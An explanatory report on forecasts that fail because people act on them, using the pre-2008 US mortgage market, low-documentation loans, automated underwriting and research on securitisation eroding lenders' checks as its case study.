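# When acting on a forecast makes it fail: mortgage lending standards and predictive models that change what they predict

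## Forecasts, loan records and the three ways a forecast fails

A reflexive failure is a forecast that goes wrong because people acted on it. The forecast may have been accurate when it was made, and nothing else need have changed since. Social scientists argued about this problem for much of the twentieth century. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, lists Merton, Morgenstern and Simon among those who thought it central to the method of their subject. Machine learning researchers now study it as performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses this term for models whose predictions influence the outcomes they forecast, and therefore the data that later versions of the model will use.

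American mortgage lending before 2008 is a large and closely studied case. A class of loans builds up a good repayment record, which lenders take as evidence that such loans are safe, so they make many more. Within a few years the record is no longer a guide to how the new loans will perform, even though every entry in it may be true.

### How lenders describe a mortgage

Underwriting is the lender's assessment of whether to make a loan and on what terms. Borrowers normally prove their income and assets with documents such as tax returns and bank statements. A low-documentation loan is a mortgage granted without full proof. On a "stated-income" loan, the borrower reports an income that the lender does not verify, and on a "no-documentation" loan, the borrower may give no figure at all. Mayer, Pence and Sherlund say in *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (2008) that the industry first devised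 these loans for people such as the self-employed, whose income varies or is hard to prove.

A credit score condenses a person's record of repaying debts into one number, and a higher number means a safer borrower. The usual American score is the FICO score, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation, which does not publish its formulas. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the house, so borrowing $180,000 against a $200,000 house gives 90 percent. If the buyer takes out a second mortgage for the other $20,000, the combined ratio is 100 percent and the buyer has no money of their own in the house. The debt-to-income ratio usually means the borrower's total regular monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, divided by monthly income before tax. A borrower with a $5,000 monthly income, a $1,500 mortgage payment and a $300 car loan payment has a ratio of 36 percent.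 A narrower version counts only the mortgage payment and here gives 30 percent. Both ratios are accurate only if the income figure is accurate.

All of these are hard information, facts that an outsider can record and verify. An income counts only if someone has checked it. Soft information is what a loan officer learns about a borrower that an outsider cannot verify. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a summary of research from its business school, gives the examples of how secure the borrower's job is and whether a large expense is coming.

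The distinction matters because of securitisation, in which a financial firm pools loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments to investors who never meet the borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government created, pioneered this market and guarantee their securities against default, which private issuers typically do not. Mayer and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of subprime lending was securitised in the years before the crisis.

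"Subprime" loans go to people with relatively poor credit histories, and "prime" loans go to people with stronger ones. "Alt-A" loans fall in between. The borrower generally has a good credit score, but something else, often missing documentation, makes the loan riskier. None of these labels is exact. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report that the Commission had not approved, the industry had no consistent definition of subprime, and analysts often classed a loan by the label on the security that contained it.

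GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, classes a loan as delinquent when it is 30 to 89 days behind and in default from 90 days. It counts loans in default or foreclosure (the process by which a lender takes the house) as seriously delinquent. Older loans have had more time to default, so analysts compare vintages, meaning all the loans made in one year, at the same age. Mayer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 percent of subprime loans from the 2000 to 2004 vintages were in default after 12 months, compared with 8 percent from the 2007 vintage.

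### What a statistical forecast is

A statistical forecast takes a relationship fitted to past cases and extends it to new ones. Suppose a lender holds files on 50,000 old loans. Each file records facts from the day of the loan, such as the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio, and whether the borrower kept paying or stopped. An analyst finds the formula that best links the facts to the outcomes. This formula is a default model, and it estimates the probability of default, $P(\text{default} \mid x)$, for an applicant with characteristics $x$.

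The lender can check the estimate once the new loans have aged. The prediction error is the actual default rate minus the predicted one, so a positive error means the model predicted too few defaults. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model assigns a group of borrowers a 5 percent risk, about 5 in 100 of them default.

The step from old cases to new ones assumes that both arise in the same way, and with loans this is a strong assumption. The old files do not describe everyone who wanted a mortgage. They describe people whom a lender approved, after whatever checks it was making at the time. Call that policy the decision rule: it covers which applicants the lender approves and what it checks. What the analyst has really estimated is

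$$P(\text{default} \mid x,\ \text{approved under the old rule}),$$

and nothing in the formula gives warning when the rule changes.

Suppose a thousand applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and none brings proof of income. A loan officer calls each applicant's employer and rejects 300 applicants because of what she hears. Of the 700 she approves, 14 default, which is 2 percent. The files don't record her calls, so the analyst sees only that loans without paperwork default at a rate of 2 percent. The lender concludes that it can approve such applicants on their scores alone and stops the calls. The next thousand applicants are similar, but all of them get loans. The 700 the officer would have approved again produce 14 defaults. If the other 300 default at a rate of 20 percent, they add 60 more. The overall default rate is then 7.4 percent, compared with the forecast of 2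 percent.

The prediction error is 5.4 percentage points. No file contained a mistake and the public had not become less honest or poorer. (Economists know the general form of this problem as the Lucas critique.)

### Three failures

A forecast can fail in three ways. It helps to tell them apart if we ask whether the forecast would still have been wrong had nobody used it.

Some forecasts are wrong from the start, and would be wrong even if nobody used them and conditions stayed the same. Duca notes in *Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (2013) that many of the available gauges of loan quality were based on prime mortgages, not on the newer products that lenders were selling. A lender who applied such a gauge to an unfamiliar kind of loan, for a borrower with a damaged credit history, was relying on a pattern from prime mortgages that nobody had tested on such loans.

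Other forecasts are sound until the world changes for reasons unrelated to them. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff, serious delinquency on subprime loans climbed above 10 percent in the 2001 recession and stayed there until 2003, while prime loans were hardly affected. The staff note that subprime data from before 2003 are sparse and somewhat less reliable. A model fitted to subprime loans from the prosperous late 1990s would probably have predicted too few defaults for the early 2000s. But lenders' use of default models did not cause that recession, so the forecast would have failed just as badly if no lender had used it.

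In a reflexive failure, the forecast would have been right if nobody had acted on it. The 2 percent figure in the example above was a good estimate as long as the officer kept making her calls, and she would have kept making them if nobody had read the figure as a reason to stop. *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) studies securitised subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2006 and argues that statistical default models missed a change in how the variables related to one another, which came from a change in lenders' behaviour. This was a reflexive failure in the strict sense to the extent that the lenders were responding to investors' reliance on the models.

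Real episodes mix the three kinds of failure, and sorting them is harder than the drawer test suggests. Jay Brinkmann, chief economist of the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), the lenders' trade body, said the last stage of the wave of bad mortgages was a recession in which 8.5 million people lost their jobs, in a statement reproduced in *MBA* (Calculated Risk, 2010). Those job losses look like an outside shock, but Duca describes the housing crisis as a major impetus for the recession. If so, some of the losses followed from the lending, and an analyst who attributes them all to bad luck will judge the forecasts too leniently.

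The remedy depends on why the forecast failed. If it was wrong from the start, the forecaster needs data on the right kind of loan. A lender can hold a margin of safety against outside shocks. If acting on the forecast made it fail (a reflexive failure), a larger or longer sample won't fix the problem when the extra records come from the old decision rule, because they only make the estimate more precise for a practice the lender has given up.

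### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

A self-defeating forecast makes its own outcome less likely once people act on it, while a self-fulfilling forecast makes its outcome more likely. The self-fulfilling kind is better known, thanks to the sociologist Robert Merton. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, which begins with "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" and ends with the false belief coming true. This report uses the term a little more broadly than Merton did, since a forecast can help bring about its outcome without having been false at the outset.

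Both kinds occur in lending. A lender who expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments then make default more likely. Another lender who expects the same may call the borrower and agree to lower payments, which the borrower then keeps up with. The second lender's forecast was wrong, and everyone is better off. A forecast that a loan is safe can also defeat itself, as when the loan officer stops making her calls and the borrower defaults.

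Self-defeating forecasts are also easier to notice than self-fulfilling ones, because they produce a prediction error. A self-fulfilling forecast can look like a success, and a lender who checks only for accuracy will find nothing wrong.

In some situations, every possible forecast makes itself wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Let $F$ be the announced probability of many infections. If $F > 1/2$, policy makers impose social distancing, which always keeps infections low, so the true probability is 0. If $F \leq 1/2$, they do nothing and infections are always high, so the true probability is 1. However skilled the forecaster, no value of $F$ equals the probability that results from announcing it.

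The example depends on an abrupt, all-or-nothing response. Suppose instead that lenders gradually tighten their checks on applicants as the predicted default rate $f$ rises, so that the actual rate is 10 percent minus $f$. A forecast of 5 percent is then correct. A forecast that remains correct after people react to it is called a fixed point.

### The American market from 1990 to 2009

In 1990 subprime loans totaled $37 billion, or 9 percent of new mortgage lending, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report. House prices began to rise faster in the late 1990s and kept rising until 2006. Total lending peaked in 2003, when low interest rates led borrowers to refinance more than 15 million loans. As refinancing declined, riskier loans took a growing share of the market. Mayer and colleagues count 1.1 million new subprime mortgages in 2003 and 1.9 million in 2005. Over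 the same two years, Alt-A loans rose from 304,000 to 1.1 million.

Subprime lending peaked at $625 billion in 2005, roughly a quarter of all new mortgages by value. In 2006, subprime and Alt-A loans together made up nearly 40 percent. Between 2003 and 2006, median credit scores barely changed, but the share of loans with low or no documentation rose from 32 to 38 percent in subprime securities and from 63 to 80 percent in Alt-A securities.

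House prices peaked in 2006. By the end of that year several lenders, including New Century, were reporting that an unusual number of borrowers with their newest loans had fallen behind on payments almost at once. New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007, and the securitisation of subprime and Alt-A loans stopped in the second half of the year. In the summer of 2008 the federal government seized Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had suffered large losses.

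The Mortgage Bankers Association's national survey gives the overall rise in serious delinquency:

| Date | Share of US mortgages seriously delinquent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–2006, average | 1.7% | Mayer and colleagues |
| 2002, the highest year of that period | about 2.4% | Mayer and colleagues |
| End of 2007 | about 3% (one borrower in 33) | Center for Responsible Lending |
| Second quarter of 2008 | 4.5% | Mayer and colleagues |
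| End of 2008 | about 6% (one borrower in 16) | Center for Responsible Lending |
| End of 2009 | 9.67% | HousingWire |

The last figure, a share of more than 44 million loans, is between five and six times the long-run average. A broader measure, which counts all loans at least one payment behind or in foreclosure, was 15.02 percent at the end of 2009, the highest in the survey's history. According to the Commission's staff, about 5 percent of prime fixed-rate loans were seriously delinquent in the third quarter of 2009, compared with more than 40 percent of subprime adjustable-rate loans.

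## Why past loans made documentation look unnecessary

The industry devised low-documentation loans for people such as the self-employed because full documentation generally required applicants to show they had earned the claimed income in each of the previous two years. That rule disadvantages shopkeepers whose profits vary from year to year, as well as some salaried people. A 2007 column on the property news site Inman, by an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, gives the example of a trainee doctor whose pay will triple in three months. If she has to document her income, she can claim only what she earns now.

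Lenders wanted other assurances in place of the missing proof. On a stated-income loan, they still verified the applicant's job and assets. According to the Inman column, they also gave the credit score much more weight than they did for other borrowers and turned away people with very low scores. In *No Income/No Asset (NINA) Mortgages*, written to the chief executive of Freddie Mac, May (2004) described the typical borrower on a loan with no income or asset figures as having irregular earnings but a strong credit record and a substantial down payment. LaCour-Little and Yang (2009) mention in *Taking the Lie Out of Liar Loans* that British lenders sometimes waived proof of income for professionals with high credit scores just to save time.

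The loan records reflect these requirements. LaCour-Little and Yang studied about 218,000 home-purchase loans, issued between 2000 and 2007, that the investment bank Bear Stearns and its affiliates made into securities. Borrowers who took out stated-income loans in 2000 had an average credit score of 739, while those who supplied full documentation averaged 593, well into the subprime range. The table counts a loan as in default if the lender had referred it to a foreclosure attorney by May 2009.

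| Year of loan | Documentation | Average loan-to-value ratio | Defaulted by May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Full | 76.7% | 37.3% |
| 2000 | Stated | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| 2000 | None | 73.1% | 14.7% |
| 2007 | Full | 75.3% | 6.0% |
| 2007 | Stated | 73.1% | 10.7% |
| 2007 | None | 65.2% | 10.4% |

Fully documented loans from 2000 probably defaulted more often because lenders demanded full proof from applicants who looked weak and excused those who looked strong, not because paperwork causes default. The zero default rate for stated loans is also based on few loans, since such loans were very rare before 2002. The 2007 loans had much less time to go bad, so it makes sense to compare loans only with others from the same year. By 2003 the average scores of the three groups were within 12 points of one another. By 2007 borrowers on stated loans were making down payments not much larger than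 those of fully documented borrowers, and they were defaulting more often.

An analyst can correct for credit scores and down payments because both are in the loan file, but correcting for checks that nobody recorded is harder. After adjusting for scores and down payments, LaCour-Little and Yang estimated a default rate of 11.1 percent for an otherwise average loan with full documentation and about 18.4 percent for one with stated figures.

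### The applicants who never got a loan

Loan records contain no outcomes for applicants the lender refused, and those applicants matter most when it considers relaxing its rules.

The earlier example of the loan officer left out two complications: her calls may miss some bad risks, and easy approval may attract new applicants. Suppose that 1,000 low-documentation applicants have the same credit score, and that nothing in their applications separates the 800 who are sound, with a default rate of 2 percent, from the 200 who are unsound, with a default rate of 25 percent. After her calls, the officer turns away 180 of the unsound applicants and none of the sound ones, and lends to the remaining 820. The expected number of defaults is

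$$0.02 \times 800 + 0.25 \times 20 = 16 + 5 = 21,$$

which is 2.6 percent of 820. A default model fitted to these loans will predict 2.6 percent for any low-documentation applicant with that score.

Now the lender drops the check. It makes 180 more loans, and 45 of those borrowers default, which brings the total to 66 in 1,000, or 6.6 percent. This average understates the risk of the added loans, which default at a rate of 25 percent, nearly ten times the forecast. Their rate is so high because they are exactly the loans that the check used to keep out.

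Then people learn that approval is easy, and another 1,000 apply, 500 of them sound and 500 unsound. Of the sound applicants, 10 default, compared with 125 of the unsound ones.

| Lending practice | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal check in place | 820 | 21 | 2.6% | none |
| Check dropped | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% | 4.0 points |
| Check dropped, 1,000 more applicants | 2,000 | 201 | 10.1% | 7.5 points |

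The model's data contain only the top row. A little under half of the final error comes from the new applicants, so even an analyst who knew everything about the original thousand would have predicted too few defaults.

It might seem that a careful analyst could allow for the people whom the officer refused. But the records put very loose limits on how they would have done. Perhaps none of the 180 would have defaulted, or perhaps all of them would. The default rate for the original thousand could then be anything in the range

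$$\frac{21}{1000} \;\leq\; P(\text{default} \mid x) \;\leq\; \frac{21 + 180}{1000},$$

that is, from 2.1 to 20.1 percent. Records on 100,000 similar applicants would leave the range just as wide. Credit analysts call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference", and it always needs an assumption from outside the loan records.

Comparing low-documentation loans with documented ones most directly makes documentation look unnecessary. Suppose another 1,000 people apply with the same score and the same mix of sound and unsound applicants, but with full proof of income. The officer reads their documents instead of making her calls, and again rejects 180 of the unsound applicants. These loans also default at a rate of 2.6 percent. An analyst who compares the two groups finds no difference, and a regression will give documentation a coefficient of zero.

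This shows that the paperwork worked as well as the calls did, not that paperwork achieves nothing. The lender is now considering making loans without any check, and neither group includes loans of that kind.

### Credit scores take over from underwriters

The loan officer in the example judges applications better than many real underwriters seem to have done. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes how lenders assessed applications before 1990. Underwriters applied "knockout rules", which set maximum values for the loan-to-value ratio, the debt-to-income ratio and so on. The usual limits were 28 percent of income for the housing payment and 36 percent for all regular debts. An application that met every limit was easy to approve. In marginal cases, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a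 large down payment made up for a high debt-to-income ratio. Mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn which of these trade-offs were safe.

In the early 1990s lenders tried to program computers to imitate underwriters. This was difficult because underwriters worked largely by intuition and could not explain their method. It was also a poor goal, since a faithful imitation would reproduce their mistakes. Other firms ignored how underwriters thought and fitted default models to large sets of old loans. They found that credit scores, though designed for unsecured debts such as credit cards, predicted mortgage default well. In Freddie Mac's data, borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as borrowers with scores above 660.

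The debt-to-income ratio, by contrast, added little to the predictions once a model included the other facts. Foote and colleagues argue that this result, which surprised people at the time, is what we should expect. Borrowers usually default when they suffer a blow such as losing a job and also owe more than the house is worth, so that selling it won't pay off the loan. The change in a borrower's income after the loan is therefore what matters, and a low ratio on the day of the loan gives little protection against a large fall. Consider two borrowers who each earn $5,000 a month, one with a $1,500 payment and the other with a $2,000 payment. If both lose their jobs and have no savings, neither can pay. The lower ratio helps only if income falls moderately, by an amount that the first borrower could absorb and the second could not.

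The way lenders chose their borrowers may also have weakened the relationship in the data. Under the old limits, an applicant with a high debt-to-income ratio usually got a loan only if an underwriter saw some offsetting strength. The high-ratio loans in the data were therefore an unusually good selection, and some of the borrowers' strengths may never have been recorded. Foote and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on this selection effect, and I see no reason to doubt that the relationship would still be weak without it. But lenders couldn't tell from those loans how weak it would be among applicants whom underwriters had refused.

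The new models changed who could borrow. Foote and colleagues open with the case of Louise Beyler of Gainesville, Georgia, a self-employed woman who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The mortgage payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, far above the usual 28 percent. Many lenders would have refused her, but with automated underwriting she was approved in three days. The story comes from a 1996 article promoting the technology and ends with the approval, so it doesn't show how the loan turned out. Her payments were high relative to her income, but nothing in the story suggests that the lender accepted her income figure without checking it.

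A one-page scorecard from Freddie Mac, the Gold Measure Worksheet, shows how the trade-offs worked. The underwriter added up "risk units", and a loan with 15 or fewer met the company's standards. Foote and colleagues apply it to hypothetical loans, including two with a loan-to-value ratio of 90 percent. One borrower has a debt-to-income ratio above 50.5 percent, which adds 30 units, but a credit score above 790 subtracts 16, so the loan passes with 14. The other borrower has a debt-to-income ratio below 32.6 percent, which adds none, but a credit score of 640 adds 17, so the loan fails.

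Freddie Mac had an unusual chance to compare the worksheet with human underwriters. Some time after 1994 it bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender, and its quality inspectors then reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours and rated about half as acceptable. Underwriters spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also accepted about half, though often not the same loans. Because Freddie Mac already owned the loans, it could track how those that each method would have refused performed.

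Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed, and they were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind. The underwriters' verdicts predicted almost nothing about how loans would perform. The loans they rejected had a slightly lower rate of serious delinquency than the loans they approved.

This is strong evidence for the worksheet, but it only partly fills the gap left by refused applicants, because the original lender had already approved all 1,000 loans. The buyers had come through a program for lower-income households that required a financial counseling course. The underwriters who did so badly were giving the files a second review, long after anyone could have questioned the applicants. The contest shows that they added nothing at that stage, but it doesn't show how much the original lender's checks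 had contributed or how the applicants that lender refused would have performed.

The same limit applies to a later test on these loans. Freddie Mac released its automated system, Loan Prospector, in 1995, and that year's version would have accepted 44.8 percent of them. Those loans became 90 days delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate for the whole group. The 2000 version would have accepted more than 87 percent, and the delinquency rate for those loans was still 30 percent below average. Good results did lead Freddie Mac to loosen its standards, and its acceptance rates rose quickly in these years as the system became more accurate and the company grew more confident in it.

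*Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) measures how this affected lending by comparing the first lenders to use Loan Prospector with the first to use Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter. Both systems saved time, but Desktop Underwriter at first only applied Fannie Mae's existing rules, so a difference between the two groups of lenders should come from Freddie Mac's new standards. Lenders who adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high loan-to-income ratios by 18 percent, from a starting level of 15 percent of the market. According to one 1996 report, the system accepted debt-to-income ratios as high as 72 percent.

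At first, a borrower with such a ratio needed an offsetting strength, such as good credit, a large down payment or plenty of savings. By 1999 both companies were allowing high ratios in a much broader range of cases. Stated-income loans went the same way a few years later: lenders made an exception for strong borrowers, then extended it to people who lacked the strengths that had made it safe. (Foote and colleagues do not blame the 1990s changes for the boom of the 2000s, which they attribute to expectations of rising house prices.)

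### From looser ratios to missing paperwork

Lenders' relaxation of income ratios is well documented, but there is much less evidence that they also stopped asking for proof of income because past loans had done well without it.

Asking for proof of income can be useful even if the ratio calculated from it predicts very little. A lender who verifies income and accepts a ratio of 45 percent knows how stretched the borrower is, while a lender who takes the income on trust does not. Asking for documents can also keep out bad loans by deterring riskier applicants. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida (2015) found that most of the extra risk in low-documentation loans came from borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to.

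In a July 1995 letter, Freddie Mac recommended that its lenders use credit scores as a guide to how closely they should examine an applicant. Lenders were to give a basic review to applicants with scores above 660 and a particularly detailed one to those with scores below 620. A score of 720 or more could help justify a debt-to-income ratio somewhat above the guidelines. But Freddie Mac also told lenders to document each file thoroughly and reminded them that they were still responsible for the underwriting.

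One of Freddie Mac's worked cases concerns "Kim", who has a score of 730 and a total debt-to-income ratio of 41 percent. Her loan is acceptable, but it becomes unacceptable if her credit union reports two late mortgage payments and a repossessed car that did not appear in her credit report, even though her score is still 730. Freddie Mac was recommending the score as an aid to checking, and in this example checking reveals problems that the score did not reflect.

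The letter is attached to testimony before Congress. Pinto (2008), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's Key Role in Subprime Lending*, also says that both companies announced in the early 1990s that they would stop buying low-documentation loans because the risk was too high. Pinto had been Fannie Mae's chief credit officer in the late 1980s and was arguing that the two companies had caused the crisis. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accuses him of serious errors, so his estimates need more caution than the internal documents he quotes. If he is right about the early 1990s, the companies' own experience with these loans was a reason to avoid them. The excellent early results in the Bear Stearns data show that at least one favorable record existed, but not that any lender relied on it.

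By 2004 Freddie Mac was buying loans with no stated income or assets, and its staff were arguing about whether to stop. May's memo from that October reports that some lenders had raised their maximum loan-to-value ratio and lowered their minimum credit score. The borrowers, once largely self-employed, were now mostly people on salaries or fixed incomes. Some applicants who had failed to qualify with ordinary documents were coached to "lose" their income information. A large customer told Freddie Mac that lenders sometimes used these loans to keep their rejection rates constant.

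Freddie Mac's researchers had examined 7,297 loans made without income or asset information, nearly all of them from 2003. These loans were between two and seven times as likely to become delinquent as similar loans with full documentation. About 10 percent had been at least 30 days late at some point, though only 1 percent had reached 90 days. The researchers warned that the sample was small and covered a short period. One lender, GreenPoint, accounted for nearly all the foreclosures.

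May nevertheless recommended that Freddie Mac keep buying the loans, with a maximum loan-to-value ratio of 90 percent and a signed disclosure from each borrower. His reasons were that leaving the market would put about $50 million a year in value at risk, upset important customers and give ground to Fannie Mae. He did not argue that the loans had performed well. The memo comes from only one company and was written after the practice had spread, but it counts against the idea that a good record persuaded lenders to do without documents, at least by 2004.

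Past performance may have mattered more for the price Freddie Mac charged. The memo's appendix claims that this price, together with the loss protection Freddie Mac required, adequately covered the credit risk. That judgement requires a forecast of how many borrowers will default, and a forecast based on older loans reflects the checks made on those loans.

Donald Bisenius of Freddie Mac had seen the difficulty. In an April 2004 email that Pinto quotes, he suggested that credit scores might predict mortgage default so well partly because of "all the other processes traditionally required in mortgages", and that the relationship could change without those processes. Pinto says that it did. By his figures, in 1992 borrowers with scores between 620 and 659 were 7 times as likely to become seriously delinquent as those with scores between 720 and 759. By about 2004 they were 12 times as likely.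 The risk among the higher-scoring borrowers had not changed, which implies that it had risen by roughly 70 percent among the lower-scoring ones. In comments on May's memo that October, Bisenius doubted that the loans met any real need, but he was "reasonably comfortable" that Freddie Mac could put a cost on their credit risk.

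## How lenders stopped collecting what the model did not record

Rajan and colleagues built a theory on an idea similar to Bisenius's and tested it on about 2.9 million securitised subprime loans for first-time home purchases. They argue that lenders dropped some checks because they were selling more of their loans. The figures below come from their January 2009 draft. The 2015 article reports the same pattern, though its exact numbers may differ.

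### Why a lender that sells its loans stops checking

In the theory, a lender gets hard information about each applicant for free. It can also spend money, mostly on a loan officer's time, to collect soft information, which here includes whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Collecting soft information isn't worthwhile when an applicant's hard information is very good or very bad, because it would rarely change the decision. It is worthwhile for applicants in between, because some of them are safe enough to deserve a lower interest rate and others are so risky that a loan to them would lose money at any rate they could afford.

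The lender then sells each loan with probability $\alpha$. Investors can see the interest rate and the hard information but can't verify what the officer learned, so they pay the same price for two loans with the same score and rate.

Suppose that the officer has discovered that an applicant is a bad risk. Let $L$ be the lender's expected loss if it makes the loan and keeps it, and let $G$ be its profit if it sells the loan at the price investors pay for carefully checked ones. The expected profit from lending anyway is

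$$\alpha G - (1-\alpha)L,$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha > L/(L+G)$. Take an invented case in which $L$ is \$12,000 and $G$ is \$4,000, so that the threshold is 75 percent. If the lender sells 30 percent of its loans, lending to this applicant costs it \$7,200 on average. If it sells 85 percent, it makes \$1,600. Those were roughly the shares of subprime loans that lenders securitised in 1997 and in 2006.

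Investors in the theory know that the lender has this temptation, so they pay only what a mixture of good and bad loans is worth. The lower price doesn't bring the checks back, because a lender that did check couldn't prove it and would get the same price as other lenders. The lender therefore saves the cost of checking and offers one interest rate to all borrowers with similar hard information. Rajan and colleagues prove that careful checking can last only if $\alpha$ is low enough, and that lending on hard information alone is the only stable outcome when lenders sell all their loans. The pool of borrowers behind each score gets worse, as it did when the loan officer in the earlier example stopped making her calls.

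In the published article, Rajan and colleagues make a slightly different distinction, between information that lenders reported to investors and information they did not. This widens the argument to include facts that lenders could document but did not report. A lender might have a bank statement proving that an applicant has large savings, but if the data file for investors has no column for savings, the statement does not raise the price investors pay for the loan.

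In this theory, lenders can stop their checks even if nobody trusts a default model, because investors pay only for hard information, which is all they can verify. The model goes wrong afterwards, when someone fits it to loans from the years of careful checking and applies it to later ones. Whether the lending boom was a reflexive failure in the strict sense therefore depends on how far reliance on the models itself encouraged lenders to sell loans and investors to buy them, which the theory leaves open.

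### How lenders set interest rates

If officers use what they learn to set interest rates, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios should explain only a little of the variation in rates between borrowers. They explained about 3 percent of it in 1997, 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and almost 50 percent in 2006.

Interest rates also became more similar among borrowers with the same score. At scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation of rates averaged 2.2 percentage points and shrank by about 0.15 points a year, compared with about 0.05 points a year at scores of 600 and above. Contracts were becoming more standardised, which would narrow the spread, but Rajan and colleagues still found more narrowing at low scores after allowing for other contract terms.

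The bunching also counts against an explanation based on cheap money. Securitisation lowers a lender's cost of funds, which makes lending to some risky borrowers newly profitable. Defaults would rise at each score even if officers checked as carefully as before. But a lender that knew which borrowers were riskier would charge them more, so rates at each score should have spread out.

The low figure for 1997 is hard to interpret. Rates may have varied that year because officers knew a lot about their borrowers, or because some borrowers bargained badly and some brokers overcharged. In the second case, lenders lost no knowledge of risk when rates began to follow credit scores more closely. According to the published article's abstract, however, a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased, which suggests that at least some of the old variation reflected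 knowledge of who would repay.

### An old default model applied to new loans

For their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. The model used the credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate and some terms of the contract to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within 24 months. It had separate coefficients for low-documentation loans. They then applied the model, without refitting it, to loans from 2001 to 2006, when the average securitised share was about 70 percent.

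They also ran a version more favorable to the model, refitting it every year on all earlier vintages, with separate models for low- and full-documentation loans. In the table, the predicted rate is the actual rate minus the frozen model's error.

| Vintage | Actual default rate | Predicted by frozen model | Error of frozen model | Error when refitted, low documentation | Error when refitted, full documentation |
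|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 4.0 points | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 14.7 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.5 | 20.1 | 9.8 |

The frozen model missed more than half of the defaults on loans made in 2004. Its error for 2006 loans is, if anything, understated, because the data end in May 2008, before borrowers with the latest loans had a full 24 months to default.

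The predicted rate halved between 2001 and 2004, while the actual rate fell by only about an eighth. Borrowers improved on paper over those years, with their average credit score rising from 611 to 639. The prediction errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most.

Some of the fall in predicted defaults may come from the general fall in interest rates after 2000, because the model predicts a higher risk of default when a loan's interest rate is higher. With the draft's coefficient of 0.231, a drop of two percentage points cuts the predicted odds of default by 37 percent, even if the borrower is no safer than before. Refitting the model each year should reduce this problem, and the errors are smaller after refitting, but they don't go away.

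The comparison between low and full documentation is stronger evidence than the overall errors. A lender with full documents has hard information about income and assets, so it loses less information when it stops asking questions. The two kinds of loan were also made in much the same places. Rajan and colleagues ranked zip codes by the number of loans of each kind, and 82 percent of the top quarter appeared on both lists. A local fall in house prices or a factory closure should therefore have affected both groups, though perhaps not equally. From 2003 the errors were significantly larger for low-documentation loans than for full-documentation loans, and by 2006 they were twice as large.

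But in 2001 and 2002, the errors for the two groups were practically the same. That doesn't fit the theory well, and the 2001 recession is a likelier reason for those errors. Missing paperwork also can't fully explain the errors in 2006, when the model underpredicted defaults on fully documented loans by nearly 10 points.

Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test to see whether their method produces errors even when lenders' incentives have hardly changed. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999, then added the 1999 loans to the data and predicted defaults for 2000. The errors were 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points, neither statistically different from zero, while the actual default rates were 11.0 and 11.9 percent. The test shows that a model could still predict the next year's defaults in the late 1990s. But the economy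 was also calm in those years, so the test can't establish whether later models failed because of securitisation or because the calm ended.

They also asked whether borrowers had learned to inflate their credit scores just before applying. If so, the scores should have dropped soon after the loan. In a separate dataset, such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, although the default model had been inaccurate mainly for those with low scores.

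### What remains after allowing for house prices

In *Why Did So Many Subprime Borrowers Default During the Crisis*, Palmer (2015) argues instead that later borrowers defaulted more in large part because falling house prices left them owing more than their homes were worth.

Falling house prices can't explain the errors for the earlier vintages. The national Case-Shiller house price index did not fall below its level of 24 months earlier until August 2007, so most borrowers with loans from 2004 or before saw no fall in prices during the period the test covers.

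Rajan and colleagues also tested the model with the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. With yearly refitting, this addition reduced the average error for 2005 loans from 8.3 to 4.9 points, and for 2006 loans from 15.1 to 6.1. About three fifths of the 2005 error and two fifths of the 2006 error therefore remained. For loans from 2001 to 2004, adding future prices made little difference.

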